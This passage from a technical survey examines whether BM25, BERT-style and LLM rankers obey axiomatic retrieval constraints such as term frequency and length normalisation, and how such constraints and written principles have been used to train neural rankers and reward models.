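The fault may lie with the proximity constraint itself or with how Câmara and Hauff measured distance. The constraint favoured the wrong document in 82% of the cases that judges could settle, so a ranker that obeyed it would have done badly. Na's experiments had supported counting nearby query words, and the results may differ because Câmara and Hauff used only the smallest distance between any two query words.

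Better tests hold more of the document fixed. In *ABNIRML* (2020), MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues matched real documents on one property while varying another. They also edited documents and compared each with its original. A case counts as +1 if the ranker scores the document with the tested property higher, −1 if it scores the other higher, and 0 if the scores differ by less than the typical gap between neighbouring documents in the top ten. The table gives average results from the 2020 version of *ABNIRML*. T5 is another language model they used as a ranker.

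| Property under test | BM25 | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More query words, equal length | +1.00 | +0.54 | +0.52 |
| More relevant, equal counts of query words | −0.03 | +0.34 | +0.41 |
| Words in random order | 0.00 | −0.38 | −0.72 |
| Irrelevant sentence added at the end | −0.03 | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| Likely search words added at the end | +0.33 | −0.22 | −0.47 |
| Whole document replaced by the query | +0.99 | +0.98 | +0.67 |

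Both neural rankers preferred documents with more query words, though far less consistently than BM25. BERT's average of +0.54 means that it favoured such documents in 54% to 77% of cases, depending on how many were too close to call. The preference remained, at about +0.4, when the two documents were equally relevant. BERT and T5 could also tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones when the query-word counts were identical, which BM25 could not. The most convincing explanation for TFC1 is therefore the third, that query words help but other evidence often outweighs them.

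Other work on BERT supports this. Anand and colleagues describe an experiment by Qiao and colleagues, who removed words from documents one at a time. BERT's score depended on only a few words in each document, often exact matches for query words.

That explanation fails for LNC1, because adding an irrelevant sentence changes nothing else in the document. BERT and T5 still gave the longer documents higher scores. Some of the added sentences may have contained query words, since BM25's scores for irrelevant documents also rose slightly. But for relevant documents, BM25 scored the original higher (−0.18), while BERT and T5 scored the padded version higher (+0.13 and +0.27). MacAvaney and colleagues warn that publishers could exploit this by adding irrelevant text to their pages. Na objected to LNC1 because extra words often mean broader coverage, but that doesn't justify a higher score for adding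 an irrelevant sentence.

The copied documents in the LNC2 tests are also controlled edits, so DistilBERT did break that constraint. This violation is easier to defend because, as Câmara and Hauff point out, a copy adds no information and gives a reader no reason to prefer it. They also note that DistilBERT had never seen copied text in training, and its low scores may reflect unfamiliar input rather than a penalty for redundancy. *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (2024) found the same split in a collection of arguments, where BM25 agreed with LNC2 in more than 99% of cases and neural rankers often violated it.

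The constraints from 2004 treat documents as bags of words, so none of them can express a preference for the original word order. Shuffling a document's words doesn't change its BM25 score, but it sharply lowered the scores from BERT and T5, with larger drops for relevant documents.

### Combining twenty constraints

Testing constraints one at a time may also be unfair, since a ranker has to balance them. Völske and colleagues asked whether many constraints together could predict a ranking. For each pair of documents, they recorded which document, if either, should rank higher under each of 20 relaxed constraints. They trained a classifier to predict from these 20 results which document a ranker had placed higher.

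On the news collection Robust04, the classifier was right for 67% to 72% of pairs from three neural rankers. On web pages, it was right for 61% and 59% of pairs from two rankers based on BERT, where guessing would give 50%. For BM25, it was right for only 75% of pairs on news and 64% on web pages. Since the constraints can't reconstruct BM25's rankings either, the low figures for the BERT rankers are weak evidence that BERT ignores the constraints.

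One possible reason is that some constraints rarely applied. For the term frequency constraints, Völske and colleagues allowed documents to differ in length by up to 10%, but only about 7% of Robust04 pairs met even this condition. LNC1 applied to only 9% of pairs, though most of the 20 constraints applied to at least 90%. The classifier did best on pairs with very different scores and had little success with close ones.

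In a second experiment, Völske and colleagues gave the classifier the outputs of two classical formulas as well as the 20 constraints. It could then predict the outputs of a third classical formula with more than 99% accuracy, but its accuracy for the neural rankers rose only moderately. The relaxed constraints had missed something that all the classical formulas share, and the neural rankers were also using evidence that none of the formulas use.

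High accuracy wouldn't prove that the ranker obeys the constraints either, because the classifier can use a constraint in reverse. One of the most useful of the 20 constraints favours documents that are *less* similar to the query, and Völske and colleagues think the classifier probably ranked documents lower when this constraint favoured them.

### Finding word counts inside a network

Since 2024, researchers have also looked for the constraints inside neural rankers. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, 2024) studies TAS-B, a ranker based on DistilBERT that turns the query and the document into separate lists of numbers and compares them. The network has six layers, each with 12 attention heads, which pass information from one word's representation to another's.

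Their method, activation patching, starts with two versions of a document that differ in a single word. For the query "average snowfall nyc", they took a sentence about snowfall in New York and added "snowfall" at the end of one version and the filler word "a" at the end of the other. The two versions are equally long, so TFC1 requires the first to score higher. They ran both through the network and stored the internal values. Then they ran the filler version again, but replaced the output of one component with its output from the "snowfall" version. The effect of that component is

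(patched score − filler score) / (snowfall score − filler score)

A result of 0 means the component made no difference, and 1 means it accounts for the whole gain from the extra word. Unlike a correlation, this shows that the component affects the score.

Chen and colleagues found that a few attention heads in the early layers of TAS-B detect repeated words and pass the information to later heads, which combine it into the document's overall representation. The model had learned something like term frequency without being given a formula for it. They tested only the 100 queries, out of about 6,800, whose scores had changed most when they edited the documents, so the experiment can show where the network counts words but not how often its scores obey TFC1.

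Van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, repeated the work and found that the original code put the filler word in the wrong place. After correcting this, they traced the effect to three heads instead of four. The main finding held, but the same heads had the opposite effect when the extra word came at the start of the document. They discarded another of the original experiments, which replaced a query word with filler wherever it occurred. Only about 10% of the documents contained the word, so the replacement left most of them unchanged. A second reproduction, *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (2025), extends the method to other languages and to document length.

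Van Marken and Petcu also ran the cleanest test of TFC1 on a neural ranker. They repeatedly added the same query word to a document, using filler to keep the lengths equal. Adding a second copy lowered the score in about 8% of cases, and adding an eleventh lowered it in 39%. The test used the queries that had responded most strongly to extra words, so the rates may be higher for ordinary queries.

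This result limits the claim that TFC1 holds when everything else is equal. Everything else was equal here, and the constraint usually held for the first few copies of the word but failed in more than a third of cases after heavy repetition. A searcher might not object to these failures, since eleven copies of "snowfall" in a row look like keyword stuffing, and Kurland and Tennenholtz had argued that extra query words should not always raise a page's score. But van Marken and Petcu note that such text is probably unlike anything the model saw in training, so the failures are probably not a defence against spam.

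They also report that, after they removed every case that violated TFC1, TAS-B follows TFC2, under which each extra occurrence should add less to the score than the one before. Their main evidence is that the influence of certain heads grows logarithmically for up to five copies. This is indirect, because TFC2 concerns gains in the score. More directly, each copy beyond the tenth raised the score by less than 0.5%.

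### LLM rerankers

Large language models can rank documents without special training by following a written instruction. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods into three types. Pointwise rerankers score each document separately, pairwise rerankers choose the better of two documents, and listwise rerankers read several documents at once and return them in a new order.

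The constraints fit some of these types badly. TFC2 compares differences between scores, so it can't be applied to a listwise reranker that returns only an order. TFC1 still applies, but whether a pair of documents satisfies it may depend on the other documents in the list and on the input order. Abdallah and colleagues rate listwise methods as highly sensitive to input order.

The argument that rankers can break the constraints and still outperform others calls for caution, because most benchmark queries are years old and may be in an LLM's training data. Abdallah and colleagues built a set of newer queries to avoid this problem. They found that LLM rerankers, which did best on familiar queries, varied in how well they handled new ones.

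Arat and Sefer (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, compared three LLMs with BM25. They had every ranker order the articles within each of 345 groups, where a group was eight news articles on one topic and the query was the first sentence of an editor's summary. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

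| Model | Kendall's tau with BM25 | Pairs in the same order, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | About 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.33 | About 19 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | About 20 |

Two unrelated rankings would agree on about 14 pairs, so the LLMs clearly weren't just matching words as BM25 does. But a ranker can disagree with BM25 without breaking a constraint, since two formulas that satisfy all the constraints can still produce different rankings. Arat and Sefer also had no relevance judgments for these articles, so the comparison can't show whether the LLMs or BM25 ranked them better.

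Another of their measures, closer to a constraint, is the share of the query's content words that appear somewhere in a ranker's top three articles. It resembles the rule about covering different query words, but applies to a set of articles instead of one. BM25's top three covered 5 to 9 percentage points more of these words than the LLMs' did, although the LLMs beat a random order by 6 to 10 points.

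Arat and Sefer then ran a separate test on 123 web queries with human relevance judgments. Of GPT-5.4-mini's top three passages, 74% were relevant, compared with 69% for a smaller neural ranker trained for the task. The two rankers typically had only about one of their top three passages in common. Every query had at least five highly relevant passages, so two good rankers could easily choose different ones, and the constraints would seldom determine which choice was better.

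## Constraints as training data, from rankers to a preference model, 2019 to 2023

Fang and colleagues repaired BM25 by replacing its IDF component. Neural rankers also often break the constraints, but developers can't repair them by replacing a single component. They can instead turn the constraints into training examples. Corby Rosset of Microsoft led two papers that did this, one on ranking documents in 2019 and one on scoring answers in 2023. These papers are the most direct link between retrieval constraints and reward models.

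### Penalizing a ranker for breaking constraints

A network with millions of parameters can fit the same training examples in many ways. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Regularizing Neural Ranking Models*, Rosset, Mitra and colleagues (2019) argued that training should favour the solutions that agree with the constraints. They altered documents in four ways and penalized the ranker if it scored the wrong version higher.

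| Edit | Change to the document | Version that should score higher |
|---|---|---|
| TFC1-A | Insert one of the query words at a random position | Altered |
| TFC1-D | Delete every occurrence of one query word | Original |
| TFC3 | Insert a query word that the document lacks | Altered |
| LNC | Insert random words from the vocabulary | Original |

The edits only loosely match the constraints they are named after. TFC1 compares documents of equal length, but inserting a word makes a document longer, so TFC1-A is closer to TF-LNC. For queries of several words, TFC1-A matches the strict version of TF-LNC that, according to Cummins and O'Riordan, no efficient formula always obeyed. The paper's introduction also lists TFC2 and TDC, but the experiments don't use them.

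Each training example has a query, a relevant passage d⁺ and a less relevant one d⁻. If s is the ranker's score and a star marks the altered version of a passage, the loss is

max(0, ε − (s(d⁺) − s(d⁻)))

+ λ × max(0, μ − δ × (s(d⁺) − s(d⁺*)))

+ λ × max(0, μ − δ × (s(d⁻) − s(d⁻*)))

The first line is the ordinary training loss, which falls to zero once the relevant passage leads by at least ε. The other two lines compare each passage with its altered version. δ is 1 if the original should score higher and −1 if the altered version should, μ is the required lead, and λ sets the weight of the constraints.

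Suppose λ and μ are both 0.25, and inserting a query word raises a passage's score by 0.10. The longer passage correctly scores higher, but by less than the required 0.25, so the penalty is 0.25 × (0.25 − 0.10), or about 0.04. If the insertion lowers the score by 0.10 instead, the penalty is about 0.09.

Rosset and colleagues tested the method on MS MARCO, a public collection of web queries and passages. They trained a neural ranker called CKNRM on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries, and on the full set. They measured mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, averaged over queries.

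The constraints helped most when training data was scarce. With 10,000 queries, the ranker beat BM25 only when its loss included the constraint terms.

| Training queries | MRR without constraints | MRR with constraints | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.154 | 0.200 | 30% |
| All | 0.261 | 0.269 | 3% |

The best values of λ and μ also shrank as the data grew, from at least 0.25 on the small sets to 0.1 or less on the large ones. The edits taught the ranker that query words matter when it had few labelled examples, but it could learn most of this from the labels when it had hundreds of thousands. On a private dataset of 500,000 queries from a commercial search engine, nDCG for the top result still rose slightly, from 0.440 to 0.454, on a sample weighted by how often people issued each query.

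On the 10,000-query set, Rosset and colleagues also tried each edit separately.

| Edits in training | MRR |
|---|---|
| None | 0.154 |
| TFC1-A only | 0.196 |
| TFC1-D only | 0.184 |
| TFC3 only | 0.193 |
| LNC only | 0.115 |
| All four | 0.200 |

Training the ranker to penalize random words lowered its MRR by a quarter, and Rosset and colleagues leave the cause open. The cause may be that LNC is the only one of the four edits a ranker can get right without using the query. A ranker that has barely learned to match words could satisfy LNC by scoring long or odd text lower. All four edits together gave the best result, but there was no test of the other three without LNC, so it is unclear whether LNC contributed.

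The paper doesn't report how often the trained ranker obeyed the constraints. Its results show that the altered passages were useful training data, but they don't show that obeying the constraints made the ranker better.

Later work on length constraints had more success. Anand and colleagues describe a study in which Cheng and Fang altered training documents according to three length constraints, for instance by adding noise words, and labelled the altered versions as less relevant. This improved their ranker.

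### Six axioms for answers

Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, applied the same idea to a reward model, which they call a preference model. It scores responses to questions that take at least a paragraph to answer. They argued that an ordinary preference label doesn't record why someone preferred an answer, so a model can learn the wrong reason.

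Their example was a model trained only on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. On average, it scored ChatGPT's answers lower than human answers written for a different question, even when ChatGPT had relevant evidence. Yet people preferred ChatGPT's answers to the top-voted human answers 57% of the time.

They wrote principles for good answers, based partly on published chatbot rules such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and used each principle to make preference pairs.

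| Axiom | Intended winner | Intended loser | Training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Usefulness | Answer with more upvotes | Answer with fewer upvotes | 905,000 |
| 1. Relevance | Any answer to the question | Answer to a related question | 905,000 |
| 2. Groundedness | ChatGPT's answer, written with passages from a web search | ChatGPT's answer, written without them | 35,000 |
| 3. Truthfulness | Answer before falsification, or another answer to the question | ChatGPT's answer with some claims falsified | 50,000 |
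| 4. Relevant grounding | ChatGPT's answer from relevant passages | ChatGPT's answer from irrelevant passages | 44,000 |
| 5. Thoroughness | ChatGPT's combination of the two top-voted answers | Human answer with fewer upvotes than either | 69,000 |

The pairs for usefulness come directly from votes. Rosset and colleagues concede that votes are noisy, because an answer's position on the page affects its votes and popular answers attract more of them.

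For relevance, they found up to ten similar questions for each original question, excluding rewordings, and used about 40 of the answers to those questions as losing answers. They chose these answers in proportion to their upvotes. A popular answer to the wrong question is usually as long and well written as a good answer to the right one, so the model has to judge whether the answer fits the question.

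The truthfulness pairs took more work because asking ChatGPT directly for false answers worked poorly. The prompt that succeeded had it list the claims in an answer, corrupt some of them, and rewrite the answer around the corrupted claims. When a user asked for an English equivalent of "only iron can cut iron", the original answer was "it takes one to know one" and the falsified one was "it takes one to know none". A less subtle falsified answer, about aluminium coffee pods, included the claim that transporting them pollutes the air "but in a good way".

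For relevant grounding, Rosset and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to write the losing answer using only the irrelevant passages and none of its own knowledge. They also added pairs in which a relevant passage is preferred to an irrelevant one, which is ordinary training data for search.

To test thoroughness, ChatGPT had to combine two answers, which it could do by simply pasting them together. To catch this, the researchers measured the share of each answer's word sequences that reappeared in the combination and added the two shares. Pasting gives a sum of 2, and they kept only combinations with sums between 0.35 and 1.85.

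The main model was a version of T5 with 220 million constants. It reads a question, an answer and, optionally, some evidence, and produces a single score, f. They trained it with a margin loss of the same form as in 2019:

loss = max(0, margin − (f(winner) − f(loser)))

The usual loss for reward models keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows. This loss reaches zero at the margin, so the developer can decide how far apart two answers' scores should be. For human answers, the margin is log₁₀(winner's votes / loser's votes), which is 1 for 100 votes against 10 and 0.57 for 15 against 4.

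Answers written by a language model have no votes, so pairs containing them got a fixed margin of 0.25. A pair of human answers with 18 and 10 upvotes has almost the same margin. Training therefore required no larger gap between a true answer and a falsified one than between two human answers of fairly similar popularity. In a variant, GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 100, and these scores set the margin.

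### Did people agree with the axioms?

Rosset and colleagues asked people to compare sample pairs of each type, without allowing ties. They dropped any type for which people preferred the intended winner less than 70% of the time. They also had GPT-4 judge the same pairs for comparison.

| Intended winner | Intended loser | People agreed | GPT-4 agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-voted human answer | Worst human answer | 79.1% | 94.0% |
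| Top-voted human answer | Answer to a related question | 73.9% | 93.1% |
| ChatGPT with passages | ChatGPT without passages | 57.4% (dropped) | 71.2% |
| Top-voted human answer | Falsified answer | 61.0% (dropped) | 87.2% |
| ChatGPT without passages | Falsified answer | 71.9% | 89.7% |
| ChatGPT with passages | Falsified answer | 74.5% | 93.2% |
| ChatGPT with relevant passages | ChatGPT with irrelevant passages | 89.0% | 91.6% |
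| Combined answer | Top-voted human answer | 80.3% | 77.5% |

The rule removed the pair that defines the groundedness axiom. Rosset and colleagues found that ChatGPT often knew enough to answer these questions without a search. Two other types of groundedness pair passed the rule. They rank an answer with passages above either the worst human answer or an answer to a related question, so the two answers differ in much more than their evidence.

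The rule is also a poor test of truthfulness pairs. People preferred the falsified answer to the top-voted human answer 39% of the time, and GPT-4 did 13% of the time. Some of the human answers may have been bad, but the annotators probably also missed errors that ChatGPT had written to be believable. If so, the rule discards the falsehoods that fool people best, the ones a reward model most needs to learn about. One of the surviving types passed with 71.9% of 556 pairs, which is within sampling error of the cut-off.

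### Agreement with human judges

The main test used 500 difficult questions with no single right answer, such as "what really keeps women out of tech". Several language models answered them, some using web searches, and at least three people judged each pair of answers. The judges' agreement had a kappa of 0.42, well below the usual 0.67 to 0.8 for relevance judgments. The table shows how often the small model sided with the majority as Rosset and colleagues added axioms.

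| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Upvotes only (axiom 0) | 38.3% |
| Axioms 0 and 1 | 34.2% |
| Axioms 0 to 2 | 56.5% |
| Axioms 0 to 4 | 65.9% |
| All axioms | 66.8% |
| GPT-4, in 2023 | 65.4%, with 8.9% ties |

Rosset and colleagues concluded that their small model agreed with people more often than GPT-4 did, and suggested that GPT-4 might be overkill for scoring preferences. The small model's lead of 1.4 percentage points depends on how ties are counted, and the table appears to count them as failures to agree. GPT-4 would have reached about 70% with half credit for ties, and about 72% with tied pairs excluded. However, GPT-4 had the advantage of seeing all the answers to a question at once, while the small model scored each one separately.

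Neither result is high for this test. It compared nine pairs of systems, such as GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and people usually had a favourite in each pair. A judge that always picked the favourite without reading the answers would have agreed with people about 71% of the time, averaged over the nine pairs. Such a judge would need to know the favourites in advance, but the figure shows how much the test depends on telling strong systems from weak ones.

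The scores below 50% are more surprising than the small lead over GPT-4. The model trained on axioms 0 and 1 had learned to distinguish the answers people liked from those they didn't, but it usually scored the disliked ones higher. Reversing its every verdict would have produced 65.8% agreement, almost as much as the full model achieved. It ranked GPT-4's answers last on average and those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, first. A feature such as length or style could cause this reversal. Rosset and colleagues don't report how well a judge that always chose the longer answer would have done on these questions.

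They do report it for the WebGPT comparisons, a public set of answers from a language model that searches the web. On 17,622 pairs with a clear human preference, the full small model was right 58.1% of the time and choosing the longer answer was right 56.7% of the time, a difference of about 250 pairs. A version with 7 billion parameters reached 59.9%, or 61.3% with GPT-4's margins. An open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored 76.5%, but it had trained on WebGPT data.

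Adding relevance pairs to the training data made the model much better at ranking Stack Exchange answers. Its MRR for the top-voted answer rose from 0.312 with upvotes alone to 0.643, and adding the other four axioms raised it only to 0.646. GPT-4 scored 0.455. However, the test mixed the real answers with about 40 answers to related questions, and Rosset and colleagues had built the relevance pairs the same way, so their model, unlike GPT-4, had been trained on this task. The gain carried over to questions from Reddit, which were not in the training data, though the wrong answers there also came from related questions.

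### When one axiom undid another

Rosset and colleagues also tested whether the model preferred the answer ChatGPT gave with passages to the one it gave without them. They ran the test twice, once showing the model the passages and once hiding them.

| Axioms in training | Passages shown | Passages hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 70.0% |
| 0 and 1 | 53.9% | 77.7% |
| 0 to 2 | 69.5% | 76.4% |
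| 0 to 3 | 22.8% | 71.3% |
| 0 to 4 | 73.7% | 55.1% |
| 0 to 5 | 79.0% | 53.4% |

Adding the truthfulness pairs cut accuracy from 69.5% to 22.8% when the model could see the passages, so it now preferred the answer written without them in more than three-quarters of cases. Nothing in the two principles suggests such a conflict, since an answer can be both true and well supported.

The way the pairs were built may have caused the drop. ChatGPT made the falsified answers from answers written with passages, and in some pairs the winner was an answer written without passages. The model could have learned that text resembling the evidence tends to lose. But the truthfulness pairs also raised its accuracy on relevant grounding from 54.5% to 87.7% when it was given the passages, which would be surprising if it had learned this. The paper doesn't discuss the drop.

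The relevant grounding pairs restored accuracy with the passages, while accuracy without them fell close to chance, though this second fall may not matter. People had preferred the answers with passages only 57.4% of the time, so a model that preferred them 76% of the time matched the axiom more closely than it matched people's preferences.

The thoroughness axiom had a similar effect. The full model preferred the combined answer to the top-voted human answer in 97.4% of held-out pairs, compared with 80.3% for people. In the training pairs for this axiom, ChatGPT wrote every winner and a person wrote every loser, so the model could succeed by recognizing ChatGPT's style. In the 7-billion-parameter version, replacing the fixed margins with GPT-4's scores lowered the preference for combined answers from 99.0% to 59.0%. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that even large preference models can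 overfit to the style and length of language models' answers, and believe graded margins can help.

It is hard to attribute these changes to particular axioms. Rosset and colleagues added the axioms in only one order and trained every model for the same 16,000 steps, so each new type of pair also meant less training on the earlier types.

### Recipes instead of conditions

The 2023 axioms share a name with the 2004 constraints but are a different kind of statement. A constraint such as TFC1 covers every pair of documents that meets its conditions, so it is possible to prove algebraically whether BM25 satisfies it or whether two constraints conflict. A 2023 axiom is a procedure for constructing pairs of answers, with the expectation that one answer will usually be better. Among the pair types that passed the human check, the expected answer was better 72% to 89% of the time, depending on the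 type.

The only way to check a model against such an axiom is to make more pairs with the same recipe and count how many the model orders correctly, so a model can score well by using any shortcut the recipe leaves open. Rosset and colleagues also could find the clash between truthfulness and groundedness only by training the model and measuring the result, not by reasoning about the definitions.

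The recipes also depend on the language model used. ChatGPT's answers with and without passages were too alike because it had already learned the material, and a model that had learned more would probably produce even weaker pairs. The 2019 edits fall between the two kinds of statement. They don't keep all the conditions of the original constraints, but each changes a document in one known way and leaves the rest unchanged.

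### Follow-up work

Rosset and colleagues never used their preference model to train a language model, so their results can't show whether training against its score would improve answers or exploit its weaknesses. They came closest with a research assistant in which the preference model chose search queries and passages for Vicuna-13B, a small open language model. This version scored slightly better than one that used the search results as returned.

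There seems to be no independent replication, and the model's release did little to make one easier. Rosset and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the conference version that they intended to release the data and model. The model's Hugging Face page, corbyrosset's *axiomatic_preference_model*, has an empty description and was last updated on 2 December 2023. On 6 December, a user asked about the timeline for a release in odellus's *let's see it!* (2023), and the thread shows no reply.

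Rosset, Chung and colleagues (2024) later collected about 96,000 search queries in *Researchy Questions*. Like the 500 test questions, these queries need research and have no single correct answer. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained a language model directly on preferences between pairs of answers, partly because a single score can't represent circular preferences. They used GPT-4 as the judge.

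*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, has since supplied some of the missing evidence with similar training pairs. It also used answers to other questions as losers, but took them from random questions instead of related ones. An answer that wins on its own question can then lose on another, so its length or formatting no longer predicts the result. *RRM* added pairs in which neither answer belongs to the question, and labelled these as ties.

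This raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 80.6% to 84.2%. When Liu and colleagues trained language models with the old and new reward models, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. This suggests that relevance pairs can improve the language model as well as the reward model's benchmark score, though the tie pairs may account for part of the improvement.

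Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, came closer to the 2019 method, although they cite neither of Rosset's papers on axioms. They had a language model rewrite an answer to make it better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, while changing as little else as possible. They also placed pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labelled them as ties. For these pairs, the loss is

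−½ × [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. It is smallest when the scores are equal, so it trains the model to ignore differences that have nothing to do with the question.

In one comparison on RewardBench, this method reached 87.8%, against 82.5% for the method of Liu and colleagues and 81.2% for ordinary training. The rewritten answers did worse alone than with any kind of tie pair that Srivastava and colleagues tried. The model apparently needed examples of what should not affect the score as well as what should, and neither of Rosset's papers had included ties. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, however, the new method trailed the older one in three of six comparisons. Srivastava and colleagues concede that a language model can't be relied on to change exactly one attribute of an answer, so even these pairs only approximate holding everything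 else equal.

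## Written principles and rubrics in reward models, 2022 to 2026

Rosset and colleagues used principles only to build training pairs, so their finished model scored answers with no principle in its input. Other developers have used written principles at different points, from labelling training pairs to supplying a separate rubric for each question. A principle used only for labelling is fixed once training ends, but developers can change one supplied with each answer at any time.

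### Principles that label training pairs

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) aimed to train Anthropic's assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. They collected 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour and generated two answers to each. A second language model, the feedback model, received the conversation, both answers and one of 16 principles, and chose answer A or B. One principle was to choose the less harmful response, the one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

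The label is the probability p that the feedback model gives to A, rescaled so that A and B add up to 1. With a graded label, the usual loss for reward models becomes

−p × log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) × log σ(−Δ)

where Δ is A's score minus B's. It is smallest when Δ = ln(p / (1 − p)), so a label of 0.8 trains the reward model to put A ahead by 1.39.

Bai and colleagues drew one principle at random for each pair of responses, so the reward model learns an average of the principles' judgments over many similar pairs. If 12 of the 16 principles would give response A a 0.9 probability of being preferred and the other four would give it 0.3, the average is 0.75, and the reward model learns to score A about 1.10 higher than B. They trained a single reward model on these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

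Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. However, the baseline was at a disadvantage because workers in the test were told to prefer answers that explain an objection over evasive ones, while its harm labels dated from a period when workers had rewarded evasion. Part of the gain therefore came from training toward a different target. This still supports using principles, because changing the target took a few new sentences instead of a new round of labelling.

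### Principles supplied with each answer

*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) trains a reward model that takes a question, an answer and a list of principles, and returns one score. To create the training data, Sun and colleagues had a language model compare two answers, A and B, under each principle separately. The preference score for a principle is ln P(A) − ln P(B), where P is the model's probability of choosing that answer, averaged over both orders of the answers. They then picked several principles at random, reversed the meaning of some, and took the label from the principle whose preference score had the largest absolute value.

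If the preference scores are 0.9 for conciseness, 0.8 for helpfulness and −1.5 for honesty, their sum is 0.2, which would favour A, but B wins because the honesty score has the largest magnitude. If honesty is one of the reversed principles, its score becomes 1.5 and A wins. So the same two answers can appear with opposite labels, and the model can only get both right by using the text of the principles. The reversed principles also taught the model to handle prohibitions.

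Sun and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Dromedary-2, against these scores, with three principles drawn at random for each question. It scored 7.37 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chatbot test graded by GPT-4, compared with 6.88 for Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat of the same size. But Dromedary-2 had already scored 6.91 before this stage, so training against the reward model added only 0.46. On another test, AlpacaEval, LLaMA-2-Chat scored higher, with 92.7% to Dromedary-2's 88.3%. Sun and colleagues list no human preference labels for their system, yet they pre-trained its reward model on 160,000 human preferences published by Anthropic.

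*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to groups of answers. Its 8-billion-parameter model reads one principle, a question and several answers, writes out its reasoning, and then scores and ranks the answers. The principle has to specify in words which goal comes first, because no formula combines different goals.

They tested it on 50 principles that were not in the training data. It ordered 81.9% of answer pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for the model it was built from and 82.5% for the much larger GPT-4.1. Four language models set the correct order by consensus, and human annotators then checked it. GPT-4.1 was one of the four, so its score is probably inflated.

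### Graded propositions with fitted weights

OpenAI researchers objected that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the judging model to decide what counts as harm. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke their safety policy into propositions that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model acting as grader estimates the probability φ that each proposition is true. The total reward is

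R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where R_helpful is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness. (Some of the φ terms are combined classes, such as "ideal answer", which the researchers computed from the propositions.)

Training sets the weights using answers whose order is known from the policy. The loss, which Rosset and colleagues also used, reaches zero once the better answer's total reward leads by 1. Suppose two refusals differ only in tone. The grader gives "judgmental" a probability of 0.90 for one and 0.05 for the other, and the weight on "judgmental" is −1.5. The rules therefore score the polite refusal 1.28 higher. If the helpfulness model scores the judgmental one 0.30 higher, the polite refusal still leads by 0.98, and the loss is close to zero.

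Mu and colleagues labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's prompts. To fit the weights, they generated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. Human evaluators who knew the policy well then judged three versions of the language model. F1 combines the other two columns and is low if either is low.

| Training | Free of unsafe content | Free of needless refusals | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
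| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The rules beat human safety labels on F1 only because they caused fewer needless refusals, and the model trained on human labels was the safest. Their F1 lead over training with no safety data is just 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The gap is wider on a harder test of 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, where a moderation model passed 74% of answers from the model with no safety training, 96% with the rules and 99% with human labels.

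### Principles that the reward model writes

A fixed list of principles can't suit every question. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model at the Chinese company DeepSeek to write its own. DeepSeek-GRM reads a question and any number of answers, writes principles for that case, critiques each answer against them, and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. In training, it received a reward of +1 when the best answer got the highest score and −1 otherwise, so its principles were rewarded only through the scores they led to.

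Because the model writes something different each time, developers can run it k times and add the scores:

total for answer i = S(i, 1) + S(i, 2) + … + S(i, k)

Each run produces new principles, and totals over 32 runs can range from 32 to 320, so fewer answers tie. Liu and colleagues also trained a second reward model to identify the more reliable half of the runs, and counted only those. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 69.9% with one run to 71.0% with 32 and 72.8% with the filter. GPT-4o, used as an ordinary judge, scored 71.3%.

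*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses two models. One writes criteria from the question alone, and the other uses those criteria to choose between two answers. Both learn from ordinary preference pairs and get the same reward for a correct choice. Because the first model isn't given the answers, it can't write criteria to fit a verdict it has already reached, a problem that DeepSeek-GRM does nothing to prevent.

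### A rubric for each question

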